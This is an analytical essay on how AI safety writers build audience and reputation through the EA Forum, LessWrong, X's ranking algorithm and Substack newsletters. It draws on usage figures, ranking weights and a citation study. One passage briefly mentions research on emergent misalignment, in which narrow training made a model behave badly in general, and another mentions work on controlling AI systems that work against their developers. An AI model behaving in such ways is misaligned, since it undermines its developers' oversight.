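CEA cut the forum's staff from the equivalent of about five full-time people to about two over 2025, and Cheng estimated a little over 1.5 for 2026. But CEA's total staff rose from 42 to 66 in the same year, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), and it put the effort into growing the movement through other programmes. The results in CEA's growth report closely match that choice.

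| People who did this at least once in the year | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Read 20 or more forum posts and wrote a post or comment | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| Clicked a link in the EA Newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Viewed three or more pages on effectivealtruism.org | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |

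Cheng said her team had prevented a continued decline while cutting resources sharply. The table shows that usage held level in 2025, an impressive result for a team cut to about two people, but the claim that the team prevented a decline is harder to support. If the commenter's date is right, engagement had already levelled off before 2025 began. Cheng has also said she was surprised by how little the team's technical work affected engagement, including changes that had seemed certain to help, such as varying how fast posts drop off the front page according to how often each reader visits. If the engineers' work had little effect on usage, losing engineers would have little effect either, and usage may have held level simply because everyone who was going to leave after FTX had already left.

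In January 2025 she guessed, with low confidence, that the forum already had fewer staff than it needed to keep its value. She later worried that further cuts could destroy most of that value, much as neglect had nearly ended LessWrong before 2017. Usage figures haven't supported this so far, but she was mainly worried about the quality of discussion, which login counts don't measure. By 2026 she no longer trusted the community to correct itself, and said she would prefer a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet. She wanted to copy LessWrong's public section for rejected posts, even though she expected it to mean fewer people posting, at least at first.

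Organised events also keep usage figures up. CEA reported that the forum's Giving Season event, in which charities and donors discuss where money should go, drew a record 113 posts in 2025. That's a good sign for the event, but many of the posts came from organisations seeking donors, and the total is very little evidence of activity in AI safety.

### Why visits are a poor measure of standing

Habryka's earlier estimate for LessWrong included 12 million minutes of reading a year, or four minutes for each of 3 million users. The average is low because most visitors barely use the site. He guessed that it had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by the usual standards of social networks, or 0.1% to 1% of its visitors. An unknown researcher who wants a reputation in AI safety needs some of this small group to read and remember the work. A million extra visitors who stay for one page won't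 help much. The loss of fifty senior researchers could do real damage without visibly changing the traffic.

Chatbots make the visitor numbers even harder to interpret. Habryka said language models were sending LessWrong hundreds to thousands of people a day. Three hundred a day would be about 110,000 visits a year, and 3,000 a day would be about 1.1 million. The increase in users between his two totals was about 1.2 million, so chatbots could account for a small part of LessWrong's growth or for most of it. People who arrive this way also land on whichever page the chatbot linked to, so the front page and its ranking formula don't directly determine what they read first.

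Most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old, according to a reply in a discussion of the site's features. This helps authors whose old posts people still look up, but it means that a record year for LessWrong was not necessarily a good one for people who started writing there in 2025.

On the EA Forum, the totals also mix AI safety with the movement's other causes. Matt Brooks, who collected the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, found that "nematode" was a more popular word there than "existential risk" in July 2025, because some of the forum's animal welfare writers had become interested in the suffering of tiny soil animals. The number of AI safety readers could therefore have risen or fallen while the forum's total usage stayed flat.

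Brooks also ranked authors with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the author of the post, and links from people who drew a lot of comments counted for more. Toby Tremlett, whose job at CEA was to look after the forum's content, came first. The next two scored far above the rest, with 8.9 and 6.2 times the score of the author in 37th place. Attention on the forum was very unequal, so a newcomer's chances depend a good deal on whether a few active users notice them and very little on how many people log in.

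Surveys measure reputation more directly than traffic does. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising, and asked what had most influenced them. When they picked their top four influences from a long list, about 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing and about 40 chose the rest of LessWrong, compared with about 125 for 80,000 Hours. So LessWrong influenced people who went on to work in the field, though it was far from the only route into it. The funder chose whom to invite, and the answers describe careers already under way by early 2023, so the survey can't show whether LessWrong has lost influence since.

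### Replacement, addition or a split

LessWrong's growth in 2025 is strong evidence, even after Habryka's correction for AI agents, that X, Substack and podcasts have not replaced the forums. If they had, LessWrong and the EA Forum should both have shrunk as people moved their time to the newer channels. The EA Forum did shrink at roughly the time those channels grew, but conference applications also fell, which fits a movement losing people better than readers changing websites.

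The best evidence that other venues are replacing the EA Forum comes from 2025, when attendance at EA Global rose by 28 percent and forum use stayed flat. People were returning to effective altruism but not to its forum, perhaps because they had found other things to read. But CEA had also just put more effort into growing events and less into the forum, which would produce the same pattern even if no readers had moved to Substack.

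Another possibility is that the newer channels added to the forums' audience. More people now care about AI, some of them find LessWrong, and many more read or watch something else. This fits LessWrong's numbers well, particularly the spike in 2023. LessWrong could still be losing importance, because a site can grow while its share of the subject's audience shrinks. AI 2027, a forecast scenario published on its own website, had about as many visitors in 2025 as all of LessWrong. One donor to Lightcone, who had first learned about AI risk on LessWrong, expected the site to matter less in future simply because there were now many other places to discuss the subject.

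The third reading is that the two forums' traffic diverged because LessWrong's rises with interest in AI, while the EA Forum's depends on the health of effective altruism. I think this fits the usage data best, because the EA Forum kept shrinking in 2023 even though public interest in AI soared and AI risk was one of the forum's main subjects.

None of the three readings shows what happened to the writers. A well-known researcher might now post on X every day and on LessWrong twice a year, even as LessWrong's visitor count goes up. Writers might also have moved the other way, toward LessWrong. One critic of Lightcone argued that LessWrong had probably grown partly at the expense of independent blogs, by drawing people who would otherwise have kept up their own or started a Substack. He thought this was a loss because a strong blog is more visible and influential than LessWrong. Finding out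 which way people moved would require counting where each of the most active writers in 2022 has published since.

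## How X spreads AI safety work and argument

X builds a separate feed for each user by predicting how that user will respond to each post, whereas on LessWrong a post's karma affects its place on the front page for everyone. Anyone with an account on X can post immediately, and its published ranking formula gives no extra weight to a like from an alignment researcher.

X first released its ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, noted that key parameters and model weights were missing. A 2025 version contained 30 ranking weights, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that all of them defaulted to zero and that X kept the real values elsewhere. X published working values in August 2026. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that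 determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it still withheld the systems that use Grok, its sister company's AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Outsiders also can't check that X's servers run the published code, so the weights below, which come from that code, are probably but not certainly the ones that rank posts in the feed.

### How a post gets into a feed

X opens on a feed called For You. Users can switch to a feed of accounts they follow, but many won't. The average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

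*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, describes how X fills the For You feed. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, keeps the 50 with the highest scores and shows about 35. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow that resemble what the user has responded to before. The same model then scores both groups, so following a researcher makes their posts candidates but doesn't guarantee they will appear.

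After scoring posts, X multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. It also marks down repeated posts by one author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25 percent. A researcher who posts eight times on the morning of a conference therefore lowers the scores of their own later posts.

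Strangers' posts also must pass 26 checks that posts from followed accounts skip. Some use spam detectors that X deliberately set to catch too much, so a follower may see a post that the system hides from everyone else.

X can help unknown authors by lifting one post in each feed to about the 15th or 16th place, if the post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. But every small account whose post is a candidate for that feed competes for the same slot. On LessWrong, by contrast, a moderator reads a newcomer's first post.

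### Likes against replies

The model makes about sixty predictions for each post and each viewer, including the chance that the viewer will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance that this viewer takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. In the August code a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20.

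The 2023 weights favoured replies even more. After an early revision, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like.

Suppose a safety researcher writes two posts. One shows a chart from a new paper, which people like and scroll past. The other claims that a rival laboratory's safety plan can't work, which makes people want to reply. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the scores include only likes, replies and, in the last row, reports.

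| | Chart | Claim about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score with the revised 2023 weights | 0.118 | 0.425 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.075 | 0.170 |
| August 2026, viewer and author follow each other | 0.150 | 0.620 |
| August 2026, no mutual follow, 0.05% chance that the viewer reports the claim | 0.075 | 0.053 |

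The viewer is much more likely to respond to the chart than to the claim, but the claim still scores more than twice as high under the August weights. In the last row, a one in 2,000 chance that the viewer reports the claim is enough to put it below the chart.

The formula uses predictions about how a particular viewer will respond to a post, and never counts the likes the post already has. Reports and copied links are rare, so their predicted chances are tiny and need large weights to have any effect. The widely shared claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. It came from dividing the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5.

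X's feed can promote posts that draw angry replies. 404 Media (2026) covered a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that the feed put engagement above all else and showed more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, to people who called themselves Democrats. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in August 2026 that this was out of date. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said a change in July had cut ragebait roughly tenfold, though Engadget's writer hadn't noticed any such improvement.

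Bier called the July change a "15x boost" for friends' posts. The change seems to be the mutual-follow bonus in the August code, which multiplies the reply weight by four. A stranger's angry post keeps the ordinary reply weight of 5, so if users see less ragebait, it's because their friends' posts have pushed it down the feed.

The bonus for mutual follows probably matters a good deal in a field as small as AI safety, where many researchers follow each other. Their arguments will spread easily among people who already know both sides. A newcomer without mutual follows won't get the bonus, even with an equally good objection.

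### Links and paid accounts

Most serious AI safety writing is too long for a post on X, so researchers use the site partly to send people to work published elsewhere. The August weights do little to encourage this, because the predicted chance that a user will open a link has a weight of 0.2, less than half that of a like.

PostEverywhere, which sells software for posting on social media, relays a much worse result from Buffer, another company in the same business. Buffer found that from March 2025 onwards, posts with links from accounts without a paid subscription had a median engagement of zero, meaning at least half of them got no response. This doesn't prove that X penalizes links, and none of the adjustments in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* concerns them. Engagement could also be low because many accounts that post links have few followers, and because a user who leaves to read a paper is less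 likely to come back and reply.

Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code explicitly favored paying authors. It multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. It also let paying authors' posts reach strangers even if nobody in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed its author. In the 2025 code, these boosts were either gone or in parts that no longer ran. The ranking model still received the author's subscription status, but outsiders couldn't tell how much it affected ranking.

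PostEverywhere estimates the current advantage of paid accounts at about ten times. That seems too high to be the effect of a subscription for a given researcher, because people who pay for X are likely to post more and already have more followers.

The subscription also buys a blue checkmark. On Twitter, the checkmark meant that the company had confirmed an account as authentic and notable. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of EU law, one of which was letting anyone buy a checkmark that still looked like verification. Someone new to AI safety might easily take the checkmark as a sign of expertise.

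### How researchers use X

When a paper comes out, one of its authors often posts a thread, a chain of short posts that gives the main result, a few charts and a link. A well-known example is Owain Evans's thread on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task made it behave badly in general.

If several posts from the same conversation, such as a thread, are candidates for someone's feed, X keeps only the highest-scoring one. Many people will therefore see a single post, usually the first, and never open the rest. If a thread puts its striking result in the first post and the limitations in the seventh, far more people will see the result than the limitations.

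Researchers and advocates also answer opponents in public. One LessWrong user who mostly replies to other people on X said the replies were meant more to convince the audience or correct the record than to converse with the person addressed. The user found this a bit sad but thought it made public debate better overall. The 0.75 multiplier reduces the audience for these replies, since even the user's own followers are less likely to see a reply than an original post.

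Work can also spread when someone with a large following quotes or reposts it. X may then show it to any of that person's followers, many of whom will take it as a recommendation. This is the closest thing X has to LessWrong's curated posts, except that nobody appoints the curators and they can apply any standard they like.

### Whether sharing a paper gets it cited

The best-known study of such recommendations, *Position* (2024), first circulated as *Tweets to Citations*, covers machine learning as a whole, not just safety. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues looked for people who regularly shared new arXiv papers with a large audience and did not mainly promote themselves, and found only two. AK had shared 9,171 different papers between December 2018 and October 2023, or about five a day, and Aran Komatsuzaki had shared 1,273.

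The researchers paired each shared paper with one that the account had not shared. Both papers came from the same year and venue, and their authors were similar in number and in standing, judged by citations and h-index (a measure that combines how much people publish with how often others cite it). Software that compares titles and abstracts then picked the closest match by topic. This left 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki.

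| | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers |
|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 |

The paper's abstract describes the shared papers' medians as two to three times higher. That is right for Komatsuzaki, at about 2.6 times, but a little high for AK, at about 1.7. Both differences are still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Perhaps the two men were good at spotting papers that people would have cited anyway. Half the papers they shared had been on arXiv for less than a day, so they can't have been reacting to citations. But they could have judged a paper by its title, results or the fame of the laboratory behind it, as later readers would.

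Weissburg and colleagues tested for this with conference review scores. They had scores for both papers in 939 of their pairs, and found no significant difference between the shared papers and the others. They then used the scores to adjust their estimate of the effect:

$$\text{effect} = E[Y-N \mid \text{shared}] - E[Y-N \mid \text{not shared}]$$

$Y$ is 1 if a paper ranks high for citations and 0 if it doesn't, and $N$ is the same for review scores. As an invented example, suppose shared papers are 18 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top half for citations, and 3 points more likely to be in the top half for review scores. The method attributes 3 of the 18 points to the shared papers being better to begin with, and the other 15 to sharing.

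Before this adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to rank in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to rank in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller, but all stayed clearly above zero.

The adjustment only works if the unmeasured factors that attract citations raise review scores by the same amount. I doubt they do. Referees look for sound methods and novelty, while people also cite a paper because it introduces a model or dataset they need. A paper on a fashionable new model could get average reviews, a post from AK and hundreds of citations, and researchers using this adjustment would attribute many of those citations to the post.

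Other studies have found a similar correlation. *TweeNLP* (2021) describes work from 2012 in which papers mentioned more on Twitter also had more arXiv downloads and early citations, though the 2012 researchers cautioned that the mentions might not be the cause.

A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides which papers someone promotes. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge two such trials, by Tonia and colleagues in 2016 and by Branch and colleagues in 2023, and neither found a significant effect on citations. Weissburg and colleagues respond that AI researchers use X much more than people in the fields that earlier studies covered, and that AI research moves faster. That is plausible, but it's a reason to repeat the trial with AI papers, which nobody seems to have done yet. AK could settle much of the question by listing ten suitable papers each morning and sharing five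 at random.

For now, I'd guess that a post from a very large account brings an AI paper some extra citations, but fewer than the difference in medians suggests. It probably has a bigger effect on how many people hear of the paper, since many who see the post never write papers.

The study also shows how much can depend on what two people choose to share. Between 2018 and 2021, both accounts mostly shared papers with American affiliations, even as China's share of AI papers kept rising. Weissburg and colleagues did not accuse either man of bias, and they couldn't find affiliations for many of the papers.

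### The dispute among forum users

Yudkowsky is now much more active on X than on LessWrong. A LessWrong user who disliked X asked why Yudkowsky and other writers in the community posted so much on X and nowhere else. The user had been reading some of them through a website that copies X's posts, but one writer had just restricted her account to followers, so the user would have had to join X to keep reading her.

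Most of the people who answered were guessing about Yudkowsky or explaining their own habits. Several said that X and LessWrong have such different cultures that posts don't transfer. One said they would have to completely rewrite anything from X for LessWrong, and found other people's copied threads annoying. Another thought that much of what people write on X is throwaway joking that falls below LessWrong's standards. The user who had asked the question replied that some of Yudkowsky's posts on X take real effort, and that a few had already appeared on LessWrong as full posts.

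The strongest reason to write on X is the size of its audience. X has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU alone, many times LessWrong's worldwide audience. Opponents of AI safety also use X. If a false claim about a safety paper spreads there, a careful rebuttal on LessWrong will mostly reach people who never believed the claim.

In an earlier discussion about whether people in AI safety should use X more, one user saw it as a rare chance for ordinary LessWrong readers to contribute. They can't all do alignment research, but many could explain an argument to a stranger.

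Another participant in that discussion strongly recommended staying off X, arguing that it draws users into a fast loop of seeking approval. They said regular readers start to think in the style of the posts, which are short, vague and concerned with status. They also argued that alignment researchers need clear thinking more than almost anyone and shouldn't risk it for influence.

Someone asked whether it would help to think and write offline and use X only to post the result. The critic agreed that this was less bad because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. I think this is the best advice in these discussions for researchers announcing a paper. It doesn't help much with correcting the record, which has to happen quickly and usually starts an argument.

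Arguing on X also changes what people see there. If Bier's account is right, people who angrily corrected bad posts about AI were shown more of them, at least until July 2026. One LessWrong user, who had blocked X for more than half of the previous two years, described looking in on respected thinkers and finding them debating positions that didn't interest them with people who had chosen their side for political reasons.

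Some users worried about a feud with effective accelerationists, a loose movement that wants faster AI development and is very active on X. One suggested that people in AI safety should correct a bad argument from their own side whenever they would correct it from an opponent. This seems fair to me, but X's ranking gives people little reason to do it. A post that annoys your allies may get many replies, but it also risks mutes and reports from the people most likely to see it.

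The thread about Yudkowsky turned into a dispute over whether a popular writer was only pretending to be baffled when her posts upset people. One commenter called her bafflement deliberate bait and pointed out that a following on X is worth money. Another thought she was sincere, and that people gain followings on X when their honest reactions happen to provoke others. If the second commenter is right, asking writers to be more honest won't fix the problem, because the writers who become popular are already honest.

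The user who started the thread wanted LessWrong to automatically copy selected writers' posts from X, which would take each writer about five minutes to set up. Another user preferred weekly summaries. Copying would let people read the posts without an X account and would leave a searchable record. It would be less useful for Yudkowsky's replies, which often make little sense without the posts they answer. The people who wrote those posts never agreed to have them appear on LessWrong.

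## How Substack newsletters build a lasting audience

Many AI safety writers use Substack, a company that hosts a newsletter's website, sends the emails and collects money from readers who choose to pay. Readers enter an email address once and then receive every issue in their inbox, without anyone having to vote for it first. On X, by contrast, someone who follows a researcher sees only the posts that the ranking model selects.

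Email subscriptions help most with work that few people would upvote or repost. A writer who gains a subscriber with a lively post in January can send that person a dry analysis of a safety policy in June. The reader may delete it unopened, but will probably notice the title and who sent it. In *Migrating to Substack* (2025), a blogger on neuroscience and AI gave a similar reason for leaving WordPress.com after 15 years: social media sites had started to play down links, which made it harder to keep an audience, but email still reached people.

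### One subscription instead of many votes

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, emails its AI Safety Newsletter to subscribers and has also posted most issues on the EA Forum, where readers vote on posts. The forum's *Newsletters* page shows the karma of 40 of the first 44 issues. Five of the first six are there, and they got between 32 and 60 points each. None of the later 35 got more than 30, and their median was 13. Issue 5, which led with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton speaking out about the risks of AI, got 60 points in May 2023. Issue 15 got 5 points ten weeks later, though email subscribers received both issues in the same way.

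The scores could have fallen without the newsletter losing readers, because forum users who liked the early issues could subscribe by email and then had little reason to open the forum's copy. Some series also keep getting votes. Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, got between 31 and 81 points for each of its eight issues from April 2022 to March 2023. But each issue had to attract votes again on the forum, while an emailed issue goes to every subscriber.

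LessWrong can also email readers everything a chosen author posts, but the option is easy to miss. In *Substack Ho*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes one of the best-known AI newsletters, asked LessWrong's readers whether he should move his blog from WordPress to Substack. One replied that they wanted the full text of his posts by email, not realizing that LessWrong already offered this. To get the emails, readers had to subscribe on his profile page and then change a notification setting. On Substack, subscribing is enough to get posts by email.

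### How one newsletter leads readers to another

When someone subscribes to a newsletter, Substack shows them other newsletters and people that the newsletter's writer recommends. The new subscriber can accept them all or untick some. Until Substack expanded the feature in early 2024, this screen showed at most three newsletters.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends the newsletters of Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project, Redwood Research, Helen Toner and Miles Brundage, among others. A newcomer who subscribes to Forethought can therefore sign up for a good part of the field's writing within a minute. Recommendations also cross between fields. Collins, whose blog isn't about AI safety, recommends Mowshowitz alongside a newsletter on evolution and culture.

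Like forum karma, a Substack recommendation makes a writer more visible and shows readers that someone values their work. But it applies to the writer rather than a particular post, and it stays up until someone removes it, even if recent issues have been poor.

Substack attributes more than half of new subscriptions, and over 30 percent of paid ones, to its network. The company benefits from reporting high numbers. In Escape the Algorithm's *Is Substack exaggerating its network effects?*, a writer checked his own subscribers and concluded that Substack credited its network with too many of them. He accepted that recommendations had brought him some readers, but Substack attributed more than half to its network without naming the feature or newsletter responsible.

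Subscribers who come through other newsletters' recommendations also seem less committed. Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a very large business newsletter, reported on one of Substack's promotional pages that recommendations brought in 78 percent of his new subscribers but only 11 percent of his paid ones. If both percentages cover the same period, a subscriber who came some other way was nearly 30 times as likely to pay. Many people probably accept the recommended newsletters while signing up for the one they wanted, and then never read the extra ones.

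Notes, which Substack opened to everyone in April 2023, are short posts that appear on its website and app but don't go out by email. At first, according to Substack, the home tab showed notes from writers a reader subscribed to and from others those writers recommended. A ranking model now fills the feed. Mike Cohen, Substack's head of machine learning, said in the company's *Demystifying the feed* the aim was to get people "to discover, subscribe, and ideally pay". The company contrasts this with social networks that try to keep people scrolling past advertisements.

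Substack's app brought writers more than 32 million free subscriptions and nearly half a million paid ones in three months, mostly through its Notes feed. One note brought its writer 32,535 subscribers and $4,546 in revenue, or about 14 cents per subscriber. For writers who rely on Notes to find readers, Substack works much like X, because a model selects which posts strangers see. Posts emailed to existing subscribers don't depend on that selection.

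Cohen's account comes from an evening for writers in New York in October 2025. In *Fear and Loathing at Substack Notes Night* (2025), a guest recalls asking him whether the feed revives old posts by writers who are bringing in money. After the guest sold $10,000 of subscriptions in a day or two, one of his year-old posts had spread for months. One such case could easily be a coincidence, but a feed built to raise subscriptions might well favour writers who already sell them.

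### Paid subscriptions and the mailing list

Publishing on Substack is free, and the company takes 10 percent of what readers pay. Substack says an author who charges $8 a month keeps $6.61 after its cut and card fees, so 1,000 paying readers bring in about $79,000 a year. The author decides which posts, if any, to put behind a paywall. A paywall is a poor fit for someone who wants to change how people think about AI risk, because it shuts out most of the people they hope to persuade.

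Writers can also leave Substack and take their subscribers with them. Substack's *How do I export my posts?* explains how to download a newsletter's posts, subscriber list and statistics, and the writer can then email the same people through another service. Writers can't move LessWrong karma or X followers to another site. As The Write Conversation's *Substack vs Traditional Email Platforms* (2025) points out, they also can't export people who only follow their Substack notes.

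### Two individual writers

Mowshowitz moved to Substack, where his newsletter is called Don't Worry About the Vase. Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a directory entry from June 2026, dates the Substack newsletter to five years earlier and lists 1,146 issues and "hundreds of paid subscribers". That is between four and five issues a week, close to the five he says he usually publishes. His weekly AI update had reached number 168 by then, so the series must have started in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

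Zvi Mowshowitz puts none of his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, behind a paywall. On its about page, he asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford to. He also offers consulting at $1,000 an hour, or half that for non-commercial projects he thinks are clearly good. He still publishes a copy of the newsletter on WordPress.

Jack Clark has written Import AI, a weekly digest of AI research, "in some form" since 2016, according to *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026). He was a technology journalist, and when he took a job at OpenAI he told readers that he would keep writing in his spare time. He later co-founded Anthropic. Clark says on his website's *About* page that 70,000 people read Import AI each week, more than twice the number who get LessWrong's curated posts by email, but he doesn't date the figure. Import AI is on Substack, and issues also appear on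 his website.

Paying subscribers to Import AI can comment and get early access to some essays. Clark, a co-founder of a leading AI company, hardly needs the newsletter to become known now, but it lets him regularly influence which papers a large audience hears about.

### Three organisations

Transformer covers the power and politics of AI. Shakeel Hashim, who used to work at The Economist, launched it while he was a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Fellowship, and it has since grown to several staff. It belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds a lot of AI safety research and advocacy.

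According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, its funders don't choose its stories or influence its conclusions. Hashim disclosed the connection to the funders in his launch post, where he also argued that AI needs regulation. Readers can't easily check a newsroom's independence, but they know who funds this one. The funding also allowed Transformer to be free to read from the start.

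The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. Its Substack blog began in 2025 with a post about AI 2027, whose website had about a million visitors. Those visitors aren't subscribers, so the number is a poor measure of the blog's readership. By September 2025 the nonprofit had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. This money pays for all its work, including the blog.

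Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage from AI systems that might work against their developers, also has a Substack blog. It doesn't seem to have published the blog's audience size or a separate budget for it.

Forethought's recommendations list the Redwood blog as "By Buck Shlegeris" and the AI Futures blog as "By Daniel Kokotajlo". An organisation's newsletter can therefore make one person's name familiar, even though colleagues also write for it. These organisations have an advantage over most individuals because donors pay their staff whether or not readers do. An individual such as Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, is freer to change subject or disagree with colleagues.

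### The EA Forum tries Substack

In October 2024 the EA Forum's team decided to try sending its weekly digest through Substack, partly because past issues were hard to find. The team thought it would probably move the EA Newsletter there too. Substack would display past issues on a page many people already knew how to use, and a team member guessed that this would persuade more visitors to subscribe than a bare sign-up box. Search engines would find old issues more easily, and readers could share them.

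The team also hoped that Substack's recommendations would lead digest readers to related newsletters and bring some of those newsletters' readers to the digest. Staff wanted to learn how people find things on Substack, partly so they could get Substack writers to post on the forum too. One user who had written on Substack supported the plan and said recommendations had brought in far more readers than expected.

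Another user objected that these recommendations were the problem. Several prominent publications had left Substack because its light moderation meant it might recommend them next to neo-Nazis. The user suggested Ghost, open-source newsletter software that would provide almost all of the same benefits. Ghost could have displayed old issues just as well, but it couldn't have recommended the digest to people who were subscribing to other Substack newsletters, which the objector saw as an advantage of Ghost.

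More people clicked links in the EA Newsletter in 2025, but this is weak evidence for Substack because CEA was making a wider push for growth that year.

### Starting without readers

A new Substack writer has no subscribers to receive the first issue, whereas a newcomer's post on LessWrong will reach at least some voters if it gets past the moderators. Under one of Substack's announcements about its network, a commenter guessed that recommendations bring 80 percent or more of new subscribers to writers who already have over 20,000, but 15 percent to writers with fewer than 1,000. Those figures are only a guess, but the worry that recommendations favor established writers is reasonable, since they have more friends to ask for one.

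Substack advises writers to recommend others, and reports that those who do are three times more likely to be recommended themselves. But writers who know many other writers will both give and receive more recommendations, so a beginner can't assume that recommending others will triple their chances.

New newsletters often get their first readers from an older one. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a large following, helped write the AI Futures Project's early posts. In his post *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, he linked to them and said he would probably do most of his AI blogging on the project's blog for a while. Few beginners have help from such a well-known writer, but they can write guest posts or cross-post their issues to LessWrong, where users who vote on posts may notice them even if they have no mailing list.

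### Comments and corrections

People who read a newsletter by email don't see the comments unless they click through to the website. Only paying subscribers can comment on Import AI, so a researcher who spots a mistake has to pay to point it out in the comments or email Clark. Criticism on a forum is much harder to miss, because other specialists are already there and can upvote it.

Authors also can't correct an email after sending it. Mowshowitz warns that he often makes corrections after posting because he writes quickly, and suggests that readers who want the most accurate version open the website. He leaves comments open to everyone on Substack and WordPress, and invites people to report errors by email or by private message on X or LessWrong. This works for readers who care enough to write to him, but those who read only the email won't see the corrections.

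### The pressure to keep publishing

"Publish consistently" is one of Substack's main recommendations for growing through Notes. Mowshowitz does this by writing almost every day, and he admits that speed and the effort of checking mean there will be errors. One of his readers asked whether Substack suited someone who planned about four posts a year, most of them meant to stay useful for a long time. The reader liked its email subscriptions and help with finding an audience, but thought it was built mainly to show people recent work.

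For such a writer, posting infrequently mostly reduces the number of new readers. Existing subscribers will still get the next post by email, even after three months of silence. The AI Futures Project seems to have relied on this, since it published only 17 posts on its main blog in 2025. It has also set up a second blog for material too niche or unpolished for the main one, according to Reletter's *AI Futures Research Notes*.

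Publishing too much can also wear readers out. When Transformer hired more staff and began producing more stories, it limited its default emails to two or three a week and left the other stories on its website. Other writers have given up on Substack's expectations. In *Hello from my new home*, one explains that they didn't need the newsletter to make money and left to avoid being pushed into ever more paid work.

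### Depending on one company

An author's control over their mailing list is only useful if they can access it. Under Substack's *Publisher Agreement*, the company may close or restrict an account at any time and for any reason, and may immediately stop distributing a newsletter. The agreement also forbids writers to collect subscription payments outside Substack. Authors should therefore download their list regularly, before any dispute arises.

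Mowshowitz's readers discussed this risk before he moved. One was surprised that he worried about censorship, because Substack had publicly committed to very little of it. Another replied that WordPress was safer because it was boring. Nobody blames WordPress for what a blogger writes, but Substack puts its brand on every newsletter, which attracts controversy and then pressure to remove people. Later complaints were mostly that Substack removed too little. In early 2024 some writers left over the presence of white supremacists, and Digiday's *Creators are ditching Substack over ideological shift in 2025* (2025) describes a second group leaving a year later. Beehiiv, a competitor, claimed to have gained nearly 5,000 newsletters from Substack since 2021, while Substack still had about 63,000 newsletter writers.

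Substack's plans may change for financial reasons too. It announced 5 million paid subscriptions in March 2025 but hadn't announced 6 million a year later. Owens (2026), in *Is Substack's subscription growth slowing down?*, estimates that Substack's 10 percent share of subscription revenue comes to only about $50 million a year, while investors had valued the company at $1.1 billion. Substack has hinted at selling advertising, which would give it more reason to keep people scrolling, like the social networks it criticises.

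A newsletter writer still depends on other platforms. In April 2023, just after Substack announced Notes, Twitter (now X) restricted posts that linked to Substack (Mollman, 2023, *Substack was hamstrung by Twitter right after it announced a rival service*). Existing subscribers still got their emails, but it became harder for writers to find new readers on Twitter.

Mowshowitz and Clark keep copies of their newsletters elsewhere, which protects the archive but doesn't replace the readers that Substack's network brings in. In *So I Moved My Newsletter Six Months Ago*, Kennedy reports gaining about 1,000 subscribers in the six months after she left Substack, compared with her usual 10,000 a year. She thought the new subscribers were more likely to stay.

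Leaving can also save money. The technology writer Molly White moved to her own installation of Ghost and stopped paying Substack's 10 percent fee. She mentions other services that charge a flat $10 or $20 a month. Substack's fee reaches $20 a month once a newsletter has 25 subscribers paying $8 each. White also quotes Platformer, a technology newsletter whose revenue grew by about 11 percent in the year after it left Substack. Platformer already had a large and loyal readership, so a newer writer who still needs Substack's recommendations would probably lose more by leaving.

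## How arXiv preprints and laboratory blogs confer standing

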